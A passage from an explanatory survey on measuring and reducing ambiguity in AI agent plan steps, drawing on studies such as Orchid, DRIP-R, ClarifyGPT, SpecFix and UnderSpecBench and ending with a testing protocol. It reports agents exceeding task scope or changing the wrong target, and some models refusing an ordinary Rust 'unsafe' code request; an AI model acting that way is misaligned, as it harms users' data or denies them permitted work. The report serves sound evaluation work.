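- **Semantic:** a whole phrase has several meanings. To "remove duplicate occurrences" could mean deleting every repeated number or keeping one copy of each.
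- **Vagueness:** a necessary detail is missing.

A language model wrote the ambiguous descriptions, and people checked the 1,312 written for 328 of the tasks. Some are less ambiguous than their labels imply. One vague description asks for "the product of the digits", which is supposed to leave open whether to include only the odd digits, as the original task required. Few readers of the new wording would think of that restriction.

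Five models each wrote five programs per description. The conflict rate is the share of program pairs in which one program passes at least one test that the other fails. The single-model figures in the table are averages over the five models.

| Tasks | Description | Conflict rate within one model | Conflict rate across the five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchid-HEval (164 tasks) | Clear | 13.5% | 30.6% |
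| | Ambiguous | 25.5% | 36.5% |
| Orchid-BCB (164 tasks) | Clear | 23.9% | 51.0% |
| | Ambiguous | 31.5% | 57.3% |
| Orchid-BCB-Expand (976 tasks, not checked by people) | Clear | 25.3% | 54.3% |
| | Ambiguous | 33.3% | 58.6% |

Yang and colleagues highlight a conflict rate of 28% for GPT-4 and one of 57% across models, but these come from different tasks, the first from Orchid-HEval and the second from Orchid-BCB. Both rates are shares of pairs of programs, not of inputs, so two programs that differ on one test out of fifty count as a full conflict. On Orchid-BCB, GPT-4's own rate was 31.4%, compared with 57.3% across models. With clear descriptions, the two rates were 22.8% and 51.0%.

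On Orchid-BCB, programs from the five models already conflicted in 51% of pairs when the descriptions were clear, and ambiguity added only six points. The gap between the two columns of the table didn't grow with ambiguity on any of the three sets, and on Orchid-HEval it shrank from 17 points to 11. By this measure, unclear wording made the models less consistent with themselves but didn't increase the differences between them.

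Differences in skill probably explain much of the gap. With clear descriptions on Orchid-BCB, CodeLlama solved 6% of the tasks at the first attempt and DeepSeek-V3 solved 48%. A program that fails will usually conflict with one that succeeds. All five models are old, and current ones may differ less in skill on such short tasks. The conflict rate records only which tests a program passes, so two programs that follow different readings of a task but fail the same tests count as identical. Grouping the programs by their outputs might have shown more divergence between the models.

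### Four customer-service agents under one return policy

Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026), in *DRIP-R*, ran a test closer to plan steps, in which agents use tools and follow a written policy. They wrote 40 return requests whose outcome depends on unclear passages in Amazon's return policy, such as the rule that items must be in "original or unused condition". They combined each request with ten simulated customer personalities, making 400 scenarios. GPT-4.1, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.6-35B each handled all 400, and each scenario ended in one of seven outcomes, such as a full refund, a denial or a transfer to a human.

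All four models chose the same outcome in 4.2% of scenarios, and in 13.3% they chose four different ones. When each model repeated 98 of the scenarios three times, two runs of the same model agreed 44.7% of the time on average. The 4.2% and 44.7% can't be compared directly, because four runs all agree less often than two do, even if nothing else changes. If an agent chose between two outcomes with equal probability, two of its runs would match 50% of the time, but four would all match 12.5% of the time.

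Borkakoty and colleagues also give pairwise figures for the same 98 scenarios, which can be compared fairly.

| Runs compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with itself | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B with itself | 46.7% |
| GPT-5 with itself | 34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b with itself | 28.6% |
| GPT-4.1 with Qwen3.6-35B | 41.7% |
| GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 | 21.1% |
| Models from different developers, average | 26.7% |

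Two runs of the same model agree 52% of the time on average across GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, while a run of one agrees with a run of the other 21% of the time, so the two models do behave differently. For GPT-4.1 and Qwen, the gap between same-model and cross-model agreement is 16 points. The 26.7% is harder to interpret, because the paper counts gpt-oss-120b as an OpenAI model in one sentence and leaves it out of the OpenAI models in another. Still, much of the disagreement occurs within models, since two runs of GPT-5 differ about two times in three.

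Some of this variation comes from the customer's replies, which a language model generated afresh in every run, and some comes from the agents' choice of labels. In a published example, an agent approved the return of one item out of three and recorded a full refund, which another agent could easily have labeled partial. In a version of the test with airline requests, GPT-5's outcome varied across three runs in 46 of 100 scenarios, but in only 23 after the researchers merged labels with nearly the same meaning.

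The selection of tasks also lowered agreement. The researchers had a model resolve 60 candidate requests three times each. To make a benchmark of 40, they kept the 35 on which the outcomes differed and added five on which they didn't. Because most of the requests were chosen for their differing outcomes, the benchmark can't show how often repeated runs reveal an unclear policy. The researchers had written all 60 candidates to be ambiguous, but the model still reached the same outcome all three times on 25 of them.

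For ten of the requests, expert annotators read the policy and marked every outcome an agent might plausibly choose. Each request had between three and five such outcomes, with an average of 4.1. The annotators marked exactly the same set in only 10% of comparisons, and their sets overlapped by 46% on average. So people who never saw a model's answer also thought the policy left room for choice, though they disagreed about how much.

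As a control, Borkakoty and colleagues gave the agents definite rules for the unclear policy passages in 80 scenarios, and the judges' score for adherence to policy rose by 0.26 on a five-point scale. They didn't report whether the agents agreed more often, so the control doesn't show whether the unclear wording caused the disagreement.

The airline version shows most directly what a second agent can add. GPT-4.1's choices varied across three runs in only 16 of 100 scenarios, but GPT-5 chose a different outcome from GPT-4.1 in 47% of scenarios. Some of those differences may again be between near-synonyms, and the paper gives no figure with near-synonyms merged.

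### From disagreement to faults in a rulebook

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested whether disagreement between models reveals faults in a text they are all supposed to follow. The text was OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. They generated over 410,000 requests that force a model to trade one value off against another. In one, a user wants a paragraph without caveats promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its computing costs.

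Twelve models answered, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each of the two values. The measure of disagreement is the standard deviation of the models' scores on each value, whichever is larger. Three models then judged whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec.

All five answers failed in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of those where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, 4.6 times as often. When scenarios were split more finely by level of disagreement, the share rose from 0.7% at the lowest level to 9.7% at the highest, a factor of about 13. Zhang and colleagues summarise this as a rate 5 to 13 times higher. They reason that if five very different answers all break the rules, the rules probably conflict. For example, one part of the document requires models to assume good intentions and another restricts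 risky information, so either answer to a borderline request may violate something. However, a provocative request could also divide the models and make each of them more likely to break a rule, even if the text has no fault.

Answers can disagree because a loose rule permits several of them or because conflicting rules leave none permitted, so the scenarios where all answers failed are not the most relevant for measuring latitude. Among the scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, all five answers complied in 17.9%. For example, when a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon, all the models refused, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. In another 77%, some answers complied and others failed. Counting different answers would therefore overstate what the document permits, because most cases of strong disagreement included at least one answer that the judges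 didn't accept.

Models can also agree on the wrong response. The OpenAI models all refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the Model Spec they should present views from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion.

The judges often disagreed too. Each pair agreed on 68% to 77% of 5,000 answers, and Fleiss' kappa across all the judges was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude Sonnet 4 rejected it as inaccurate because it left out established science. Both had read the same document, so they disagreed about which answers it permits.

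These results apply only loosely to plan steps because the requests are deliberately extreme, the answers are text without tool calls, and a long rulebook leaves much more room for contradiction than a single instruction.

### When agents agree on a loose step

Agreement between different agents would be strong evidence that a step is tightly worded if the agents read it independently. N-version programming involves a similar assumption. Several teams write programs from the same specification and the programs vote on each result, which works best if the teams make unrelated mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption by having 27 programmers at two universities each write a version of a missile-defence program without communicating, then running the programs on a million random inputs. The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have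 if their failures were independent.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and the original specification. They combined five agent programs with 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs produced passed an entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous passages in the specification. If agents read an ambiguous passage the same way, comparing them won't reveal the ambiguity.

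Two agents can fail together because the same steps are hard for both, so shared failures don't prove that they share habits. Suppose both agents always succeed on 90 out of 100 steps and each fails half the time, independently, on the other ten. Each agent then fails on 5% of steps overall. If their failures were independent across all 100 steps, both would fail on 0.25% of them. They actually both fail on 2.5%, ten times as often, because all their failures fall on the same ten steps.

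Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined whether models make the same mistakes, which is better evidence of shared habits. On a leaderboard with 71 models and four-option questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well, so not all of the excess comes from similar training. But models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One pair from different providers, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so a tester who picked two such models could mistake them for independent readers.

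*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a newer benchmark of legal questions, reports that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, though, at least one model was right. Likewise, when agents carry out a loose step, the run that departs from the majority may be the most useful to examine, and a vote would discard its interpretation of the step.

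The evidence so far concerns questions with a right answer, where a shared mistake is visible. If several agents share one permitted reading of a loose step, there is no mistake to see. The metaphors about time are closer to this case, since responses from 15 different models mostly used a river. In one DRIP-R request, about returning items from separate orders, the models agreed in 57% of pairs and the human annotators in 25%. The annotators could mark several outcomes while the models had to choose one, so this is only a hint that models can converge where people don't.

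The value of a second agent depends heavily on how closely its defaults match the first agent's. In the earlier example, one agent gave identical runs on 60% of the loose steps, and when its runs were identical, there was still a 37.5% chance that the step was loose. Suppose a second agent also gives identical runs that match the first agent's.

- If the second agent collapses on 60% of loose steps independently of the first, and two collapsed agents choose the same class half of the time, the probability falls to 15%.
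- If it collapses on exactly the same steps and chooses the same class 90% of the time, the probability falls only to 35%, so the second agent has added almost nothing.

Nobody has measured these rates for plan steps. A tester can improve the odds of a useful comparison by choosing a model from another developer and checking that it sometimes chooses differently from the first agent on a few steps known to allow latitude.

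### When agents disagree on a tight step

Different agents can also disagree about an instruction that leaves nothing open. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 contest problems with precise descriptions and one correct behaviour each. Programs from twelve models passed all the tests for a problem 88% of the time on average. Letting five programs vote raised this to only 91%, because their failures tended to coincide. Agents given a clear task can therefore split into two sizeable groups, one of which shares a mistake, and this looks much like two readings of an unclear task.

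Agents can also act differently because of their values and safety measures. Zhang and colleagues describe a request for a code snippet using "unsafe" types, an ordinary technical term in the programming language Rust. The smaller models wrote the code, but some larger ones refused, apparently mistaking a clear request for a security risk. In a plan, "Delete the test customers' records" could lead to a similar difference if one agent refuses to delete anything labelled as customer data.

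An agent's tools also affect its outcomes. If only one agent has an export function, the two may archive the accounts differently even if they understand "archive" the same way. Giving both agents the same tools removes this cause of variation, but then the test no longer uses either agent as its users know it.

The clarified-step control can help show whether an open choice caused the divergence between agents, if the tester runs it on every agent. Suppose one agent flags the accounts and another moves them, but both flag them once the tester rewords the step to specify flagging. The divergence falls from 1 bit to zero, so the open choice caused it. If the agents still differ on the clarified step, the cause is probably a difference in skill, values or tools. Orchid's clear descriptions serve the same purpose for programs, and most of the disagreement between models remained when they were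 used.

### The deployed executor and other readers

These comparisons measure two things: the latitude that a deployed executor will use, and the latitude that a community of readers would find in the step. For a plan that is about to run, the deployed executor's latitude matters most. If the deployed agent flags the accounts in all 59 runs, it will probably flag them in the next one, even if every other agent would delete them.

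The readers' latitude matters when the plan will be used after its executor is replaced or when other people rely on its wording, such as when a company changes models, hands the plan to another team, or has an auditor compare the plan with what happened. A pool of agents helps to find possible readings, but it represents the community of readers poorly because the agents share training data and the tester chose them for convenience.

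A panel of people can accept several ways of carrying out a step, as the DRIP-R annotators did, while a run shows only one. Asking language models whether a text is ambiguous is a poor substitute for such a panel. In the Orchid study, Claude 3.5 detected nearly all the ambiguous descriptions, but only about half of those it flagged were ambiguous. Half the descriptions in the test were ambiguous, so flagging all of them would have worked about as well.

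A result for the archiving step could report the two latitudes separately: one outcome class in 20 runs of the deployed agent, three classes across five agents, and five classes that a panel of customer-database staff would accept. The first figure may change with the next model update, but the panel's figure should change only if someone edits the plan or its context, or if the staff change their minds about what "archive" means.

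## Using the spread to question, rewrite or approve a step

When runs of a step produce different outcomes, the plan's owner can accept the difference, answer a question about it or reword the step. Researchers have automated parts of this for code generation. ClarifyGPT uses disagreement among sampled programs to generate questions for the user, and SpecFix uses it to rewrite the task description.

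### Asking about an observed difference

Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, describe a procedure with five steps:

1. A language model writes test inputs for the task, and a program derives many more from them through small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list.
2. The model writes several programs for the task at temperature 0.8, and the system runs them all on the test inputs.
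3. If all the outputs match, the system treats the description as clear and returns one of the programs.
4. If some outputs differ, the system groups the programs by their outputs and takes one from each group. The model compares these programs and writes questions about what divides them.
5. The system adds the questions and the user's answers to the description, and the model writes the final program.

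For the task "Write a function to sort a list of elements", ClarifyGPT asked only whether the order should be ascending or descending. GPT-Engineer, a tool that asks questions about every task, asked five questions, including which programming language was preferred, although the task already included the first line of a Python function.

In a test with GPT-4 on a 427-task version of MBPP, the programs disagreed on 140 tasks, and the system asked an average of 2.85 questions about each of these. Ten people answered the questions, with three assigned to each task. The share of tasks solved at the first attempt rose from 70.96% to 80.80%, a gain of about 42 tasks. The share with GPT-Engineer was 73.77%.

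The participants could look up the intended behaviour when answering, because they could see the tests that would grade the program. The owner of a plan usually has no such tests and may not have thought about the choice before. The gain was similar on an extended version of the benchmark with about 100 tests per task, most of which the participants had presumably not seen.

ClarifyGPT's gains apparently did not come from detecting differences between outputs alone. In further tests with a simulated user, GPT-4 solved 68.02% of tasks on average without ClarifyGPT and 75.75% with it. When Mu and colleagues removed the three worked examples from the system's prompts, the figure fell to 68.59%. The examples helped at several stages, but a likely reason for the drop is that the model wrote less useful questions without them.

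ClarifyGPT needs programs that take simple inputs rather than files, and it is of limited use when they return nothing. Most plan steps change files or databases, so a tester would have to start each run from the same saved copy and compare the final states. ClarifyGPT also asks no questions when all the programs agree, and Richter and Papadakis showed that such agreement is common even for unclear tasks.

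### Rewriting the description

SpecFix is a method for repairing an unclear description without asking anyone. Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, have a model write 20 programs, group them by behaviour and check each group against the example inputs and outputs in the description. SpecFix selects the largest group that passes all the examples. If no group does, it corrects a program from the largest group until that program passes. A model then compares the selected program with the rejected ones and makes a minimal change to the description that should allow only the selected behaviour.

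One description specified a function that deletes repeating connections between the nodes of a network. This could mean deleting every copy of a connection that appears more than once, or deleting all but the first copy. All 20 programs by DeepSeek-V3 kept the first copy, although the description's example showed that every copy should be deleted. SpecFix added the sentence "Only keep connections that appear exactly once in the input", and the model then wrote correct programs every time. Because the model had misread the original description the same way all 20 times, the spread of outcomes did not reveal the problem, but the conflict with the example did.

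The published algorithm accepts a rewrite only if it both improves agreement with the examples and lowers the entropy of the programs. Entropy can't fall below zero, so this rule would reject any rewrite of a task whose programs already have zero entropy, including this one. The actual software presumably uses a looser rule.

Across three models and two benchmarks, SpecFix rewrote an average of 23.93% of the task descriptions. The share of those tasks solved at the first attempt rose from about 46% to 61%. Jia and colleagues report an absolute gain of 4.3% over all tasks, but their results show an average gain of 3.6 percentage points, which is a relative increase of 4.3%.

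A further experiment tested the repair's two aims separately and together, using GPT-4o on HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval. Reducing disagreement alone raised the success rate by 0.9%, matching the examples alone raised it by 4.2%, and doing both raised it by 6.8%. This makes sense because a rewrite that only reduces disagreement favours the reading the model already produces most often and adds no information about what the user wants.

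A rewrite can also suit one model better than another. Descriptions rewritten by one model improved the results of other models by 9.6% on average, but DeepSeek-V3 solved slightly fewer HumanEval+ tasks after GPT-4o rewrote their descriptions (71.13%, down from 72.62%). Someone who rewrites a plan step should therefore test the new wording on more than one agent, or show it to the people who will rely on it.

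Plan steps rarely include examples, but their writers can add them. For the archiving step, the example "An account last used ten months ago stays active" would rule out a period of six or nine months. It would not distinguish twelve months from twenty-four, since the account stays active under both. An example helps only if the readings being compared give different results for it.

### Constructing a difference that the runs never showed

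Mitsui's method for choosing test inputs can build such examples without relying on sampled programs to disagree. A model lists the open choices and writes two throwaway programs for each. The system keeps an input only if the two programs give different results. A person then picks the result they want.

For example, a request for a function that computes the volume of a sphere doesn't specify what to do with a negative radius. Given a radius of −2, one program reports an error and the other uses the number as given, returning −33.51. A radius of 3.5 would not distinguish the programs, because both return the same volume. Mitsui calls the record of the open choice, the input and the chosen result a decision pin.

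The test used Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 on the 40 tasks described earlier. When the models only listed choices and suggested an input for each, they found an input that separated the two reference programs on 77.5% to 90.0% of tasks. Writing and running the pairs of programs raised this to 92.5% for both models. But some of these inputs separated the programs for the wrong reason, such as an unrelated bug in one of them. The method identified the intended choice and produced a usable input for 85% of tasks with Claude and 90% with GPT-5.5.

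Mitsui's paper is a single-author preprint from October 2026. Its tasks are small Python functions that a model drafted, and no agent used tools. The results show that constructing contrasts can work for small programs, but it may be much harder for a step that changes a database.

The method can also produce more questions than a person wants to answer. Only 37% to 40% of the choices it confirmed concerned the choice deliberately built into the task. Many of the rest may also have been real open choices, but somebody would have to look at each one, and Mitsui didn't measure how long this takes.

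A pin can also be used to check later programs. On 703 programs written without guidance, the pins and the benchmark's own test inputs agreed 96% to 97% of the time about which reading a program followed. As an instruction to the model, a pin worked no better than an ordinary sentence stating which cases the rule covers. A plan's author can therefore write the decision in plain words and keep the pin for testing.

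### Why a count of outcomes doesn't measure risk

Before asking questions or building contrasts, it helps to know which differences matter. Ten runs that save a report under ten different file names form ten outcome classes, while ten runs that each delete one of two tables form only two, but the choice of table may matter far more than the choice of file name.

UnderSpecBench (July 2026), a DevOps benchmark by Ji and colleagues, provides evidence on which kinds of unclear wording lead to harmful actions. It varies three features of the wording. For each feature, the table shows how often agents did what the user intended and nothing else, counting only the runs in which they acted.

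| What the wording varied | Least risky wording | Riskiest wording |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the action | 50.9% | 29.4% |
| Clarity of the target | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Reach of a possible mistake | 42.4% | 43.0% |

These figures combine all five agents and give extra weight to the one based on DeepSeek-v4. Depending on the agent, agents changed the wrong object or did more than the task required in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, a total that includes runs in which the agent did nothing.

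An unclear target was by far the most damaging. The agents acted about as often when a mistake could affect a production system (64.0% of runs) as when it couldn't (65.5%). They asked more questions as the target became less clear, but hardly more when the possible damage was greater. So an owner can't count on the executor to be more careful when a mistake could do more damage.

UnderSpecBench measures whether single runs stay within the intended limits. It doesn't measure how much repeated runs of one wording differ, but it is still a reason to treat a choice of target as more serious than a choice of file name.

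### Weighting outcomes by their consequences

The chance that two runs differ counts every pair of different outcomes as 1, however serious the difference. To account for consequences, the owner can instead give each pair of outcome classes a weight from 0, for a difference that doesn't matter, to 1, for a very serious one. The result is an average weighted difference between runs.

Suppose a plan contains the steps "Save a list of the archived accounts" and "Delete the old customer table". The database has two old customer tables, one left over from a migration and one the finance team still uses. An executor carries out each step ten times. It saves the list under ten different names, and it deletes the leftover table in nine runs and the finance table in one. The owner gives a difference in file name a weight of 0.01 and a difference in table a weight of 1.

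| Step | Outcome classes | Chance that two runs differ | Average weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a list of the archived accounts | 10 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Delete the old customer table | 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Saving the list looks like the looser step if all differences count equally, but deleting the table needs attention first once they are weighted by seriousness. The weights don't need to be exact, because the order stays the same as long as a different file name is less than a fifth as serious as a different table.

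A weighted difference still measures how much the outcomes differ rather than how harmful they are. It would be zero if all ten runs had deleted the finance table. The owner should therefore also look at the worst outcome the step's wording permits, even if no run produced it.

For a plan that is about to run, a rough severity scale, such as "undo in minutes", "undo from a backup" and "can't undo", is probably more useful than multiplying the repair time for a bad outcome by how often it occurred. If restoring the finance table takes 40 hours and one run in ten deleted it, the expected repair time is four hours. But one occurrence in ten runs is compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 0.3% to 44%, so the expected repair time could be anywhere from a few minutes to nearly 18 hours.

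### A protocol for the archiving step

The following procedure for the step "Archive the inactive customer accounts" combines the methods described so far. Nobody has validated the whole procedure, and the example results are invented. The context contains no policy file. The database holds 312 accounts idle for more than twelve months and 228 idle for between six and nine months.

1. **List the open choices.** Before any runs, the owner and a language model separately list what the step leaves open. Their lists include the idle period, the method of archiving, accounts with an unpaid balance, emails to customers, and the order of the accounts. The owner marks the choices that could cause serious harm.
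2. **Run the step in a simulated environment.** The deployed executor carries out the step 20 times from the same saved state. In 17 runs it flags the 312 accounts idle for twelve months, and in three it flags all 540 accounts idle for six.
3. **Group the runs by consequence.** The tester shows the owner one run for each final state. The owner considers the 228 additional customers a serious difference and keeps the two groups separate.
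4. **Run clarified versions as a control.** The executor carries out the step ten times with the period set to six months and ten times with it set to twelve. All the runs of each version agree, so the original wording probably caused the variation.
5. **Add a second agent.** An agent built on another developer's model carries out the original step ten times. It moves the accounts to an archive table every time, which the first agent never did.
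6. **Construct contrasts for choices that never varied.** No account in the database is both idle and in debt, so no run could show how an executor treats one. The tester adds such an account to a copy of the database and writes two short scripts, one that archives it and one that skips it. The tester uses similar pairs of scripts for deletion and for emails.
7. **Decide what to do about each choice.** The owner accepts the freedom, narrows the wording, or asks someone who knows the answer.

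In the sixth step, the tester should also run both scripts on the original database. For the unpaid balance, both scripts should leave the original in the same final state, and their results should differ only on the account added to the changed copy. If their results differ on the original, the scripts probably differ in something besides the intended choice, as happened with the bug in one of Mitsui's tasks.

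| Open choice | Where a difference appeared | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Six or twelve months | Runs of the deployed executor | Ask the sales team, which chooses twelve |
| Flag or move the accounts | Runs of the second agent | Accept either, since both are easy to undo |
| Delete accounts after exporting them | Constructed contrast | Narrow the wording to rule out deletion |
| Accounts with an unpaid balance | Constructed contrast | Ask the finance team, which wants to keep them active |
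| Emails to customers | Constructed contrast | Narrow the wording to rule them out |
| Order of the accounts | The initial list only | Accept any order |

The revised step could read, "Archive the customer accounts with no login in the past twelve months, except those with an unpaid balance. Do not delete customer records or email customers." Better instructions have raised agents' success on computer tasks, but the owner should still check that the new wording produces the intended results.

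The tester can keep the contrasts and rerun the executor on them whenever the plan changes, which is safer than only rereading the plan. In Mitsui's octagonal numbers example, neither model noticed from the text that the rules conflicted, in five attempts each, but running the function on the recorded input exposed the conflict immediately.

If nobody can answer a question before the plan starts, the executor can be told to stop and ask when the question comes up. Whether it asks depends on its software as well as its model. Ji and colleagues found that the model Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in the Codex program but in only 10.5% in OpenCode. They suspect that Codex makes asking easier. For a deletion, a technical block that requires confirmation is more dependable than an instruction to ask.

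At two minutes each, the example's 50 agent runs take under two hours, but a plan with 15 such steps would take 25 hours, plus the time people spend reviewing and writing scripts. So it makes sense to start with steps that could cause serious or irreversible damage. In UnderSpecBench, agents exceeded the intended scope in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs on work such as closing issues, cleaning build files and changing dependencies, and in 59.8% of runs on tasks that controlled deployments and network traffic.

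### Leaving choices open on purpose

Narrowing every step would remove freedom that an executor may need. If the archiving step requires a particular archive table and that table is locked, the executor has to stop or disobey. With a looser step, it could flag the accounts instead. A planner can't foresee every such problem, which is one reason to give the work to an agent rather than write a fixed script.

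Detailed wording has other drawbacks. SpecFix's rewrites with GPT-4o more than tripled the length of the MBPP+ descriptions on average. Results from Yang, Shi and colleagues suggest that an executor may also be more likely to miss the rule against deleting records if the plan spells out the order of the accounts and the name of every file.

Zero spread is a poor target for the same reason, and a team can sometimes reach it just by lowering the executor's temperature. The owner has to decide which choices should stay open.

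The owner can often restrict the result and leave the method open. For example, "Archive the accounts in any way that lets us restore one within a day" permits flagging the accounts, moving them, or using a method nobody has thought of. It might also permit exporting and deleting them if the export is complete, so an owner who wants to rule out deletion has to say so separately. If the step runs every month, the owner can leave the method open for the first run and require later runs to use the same one.
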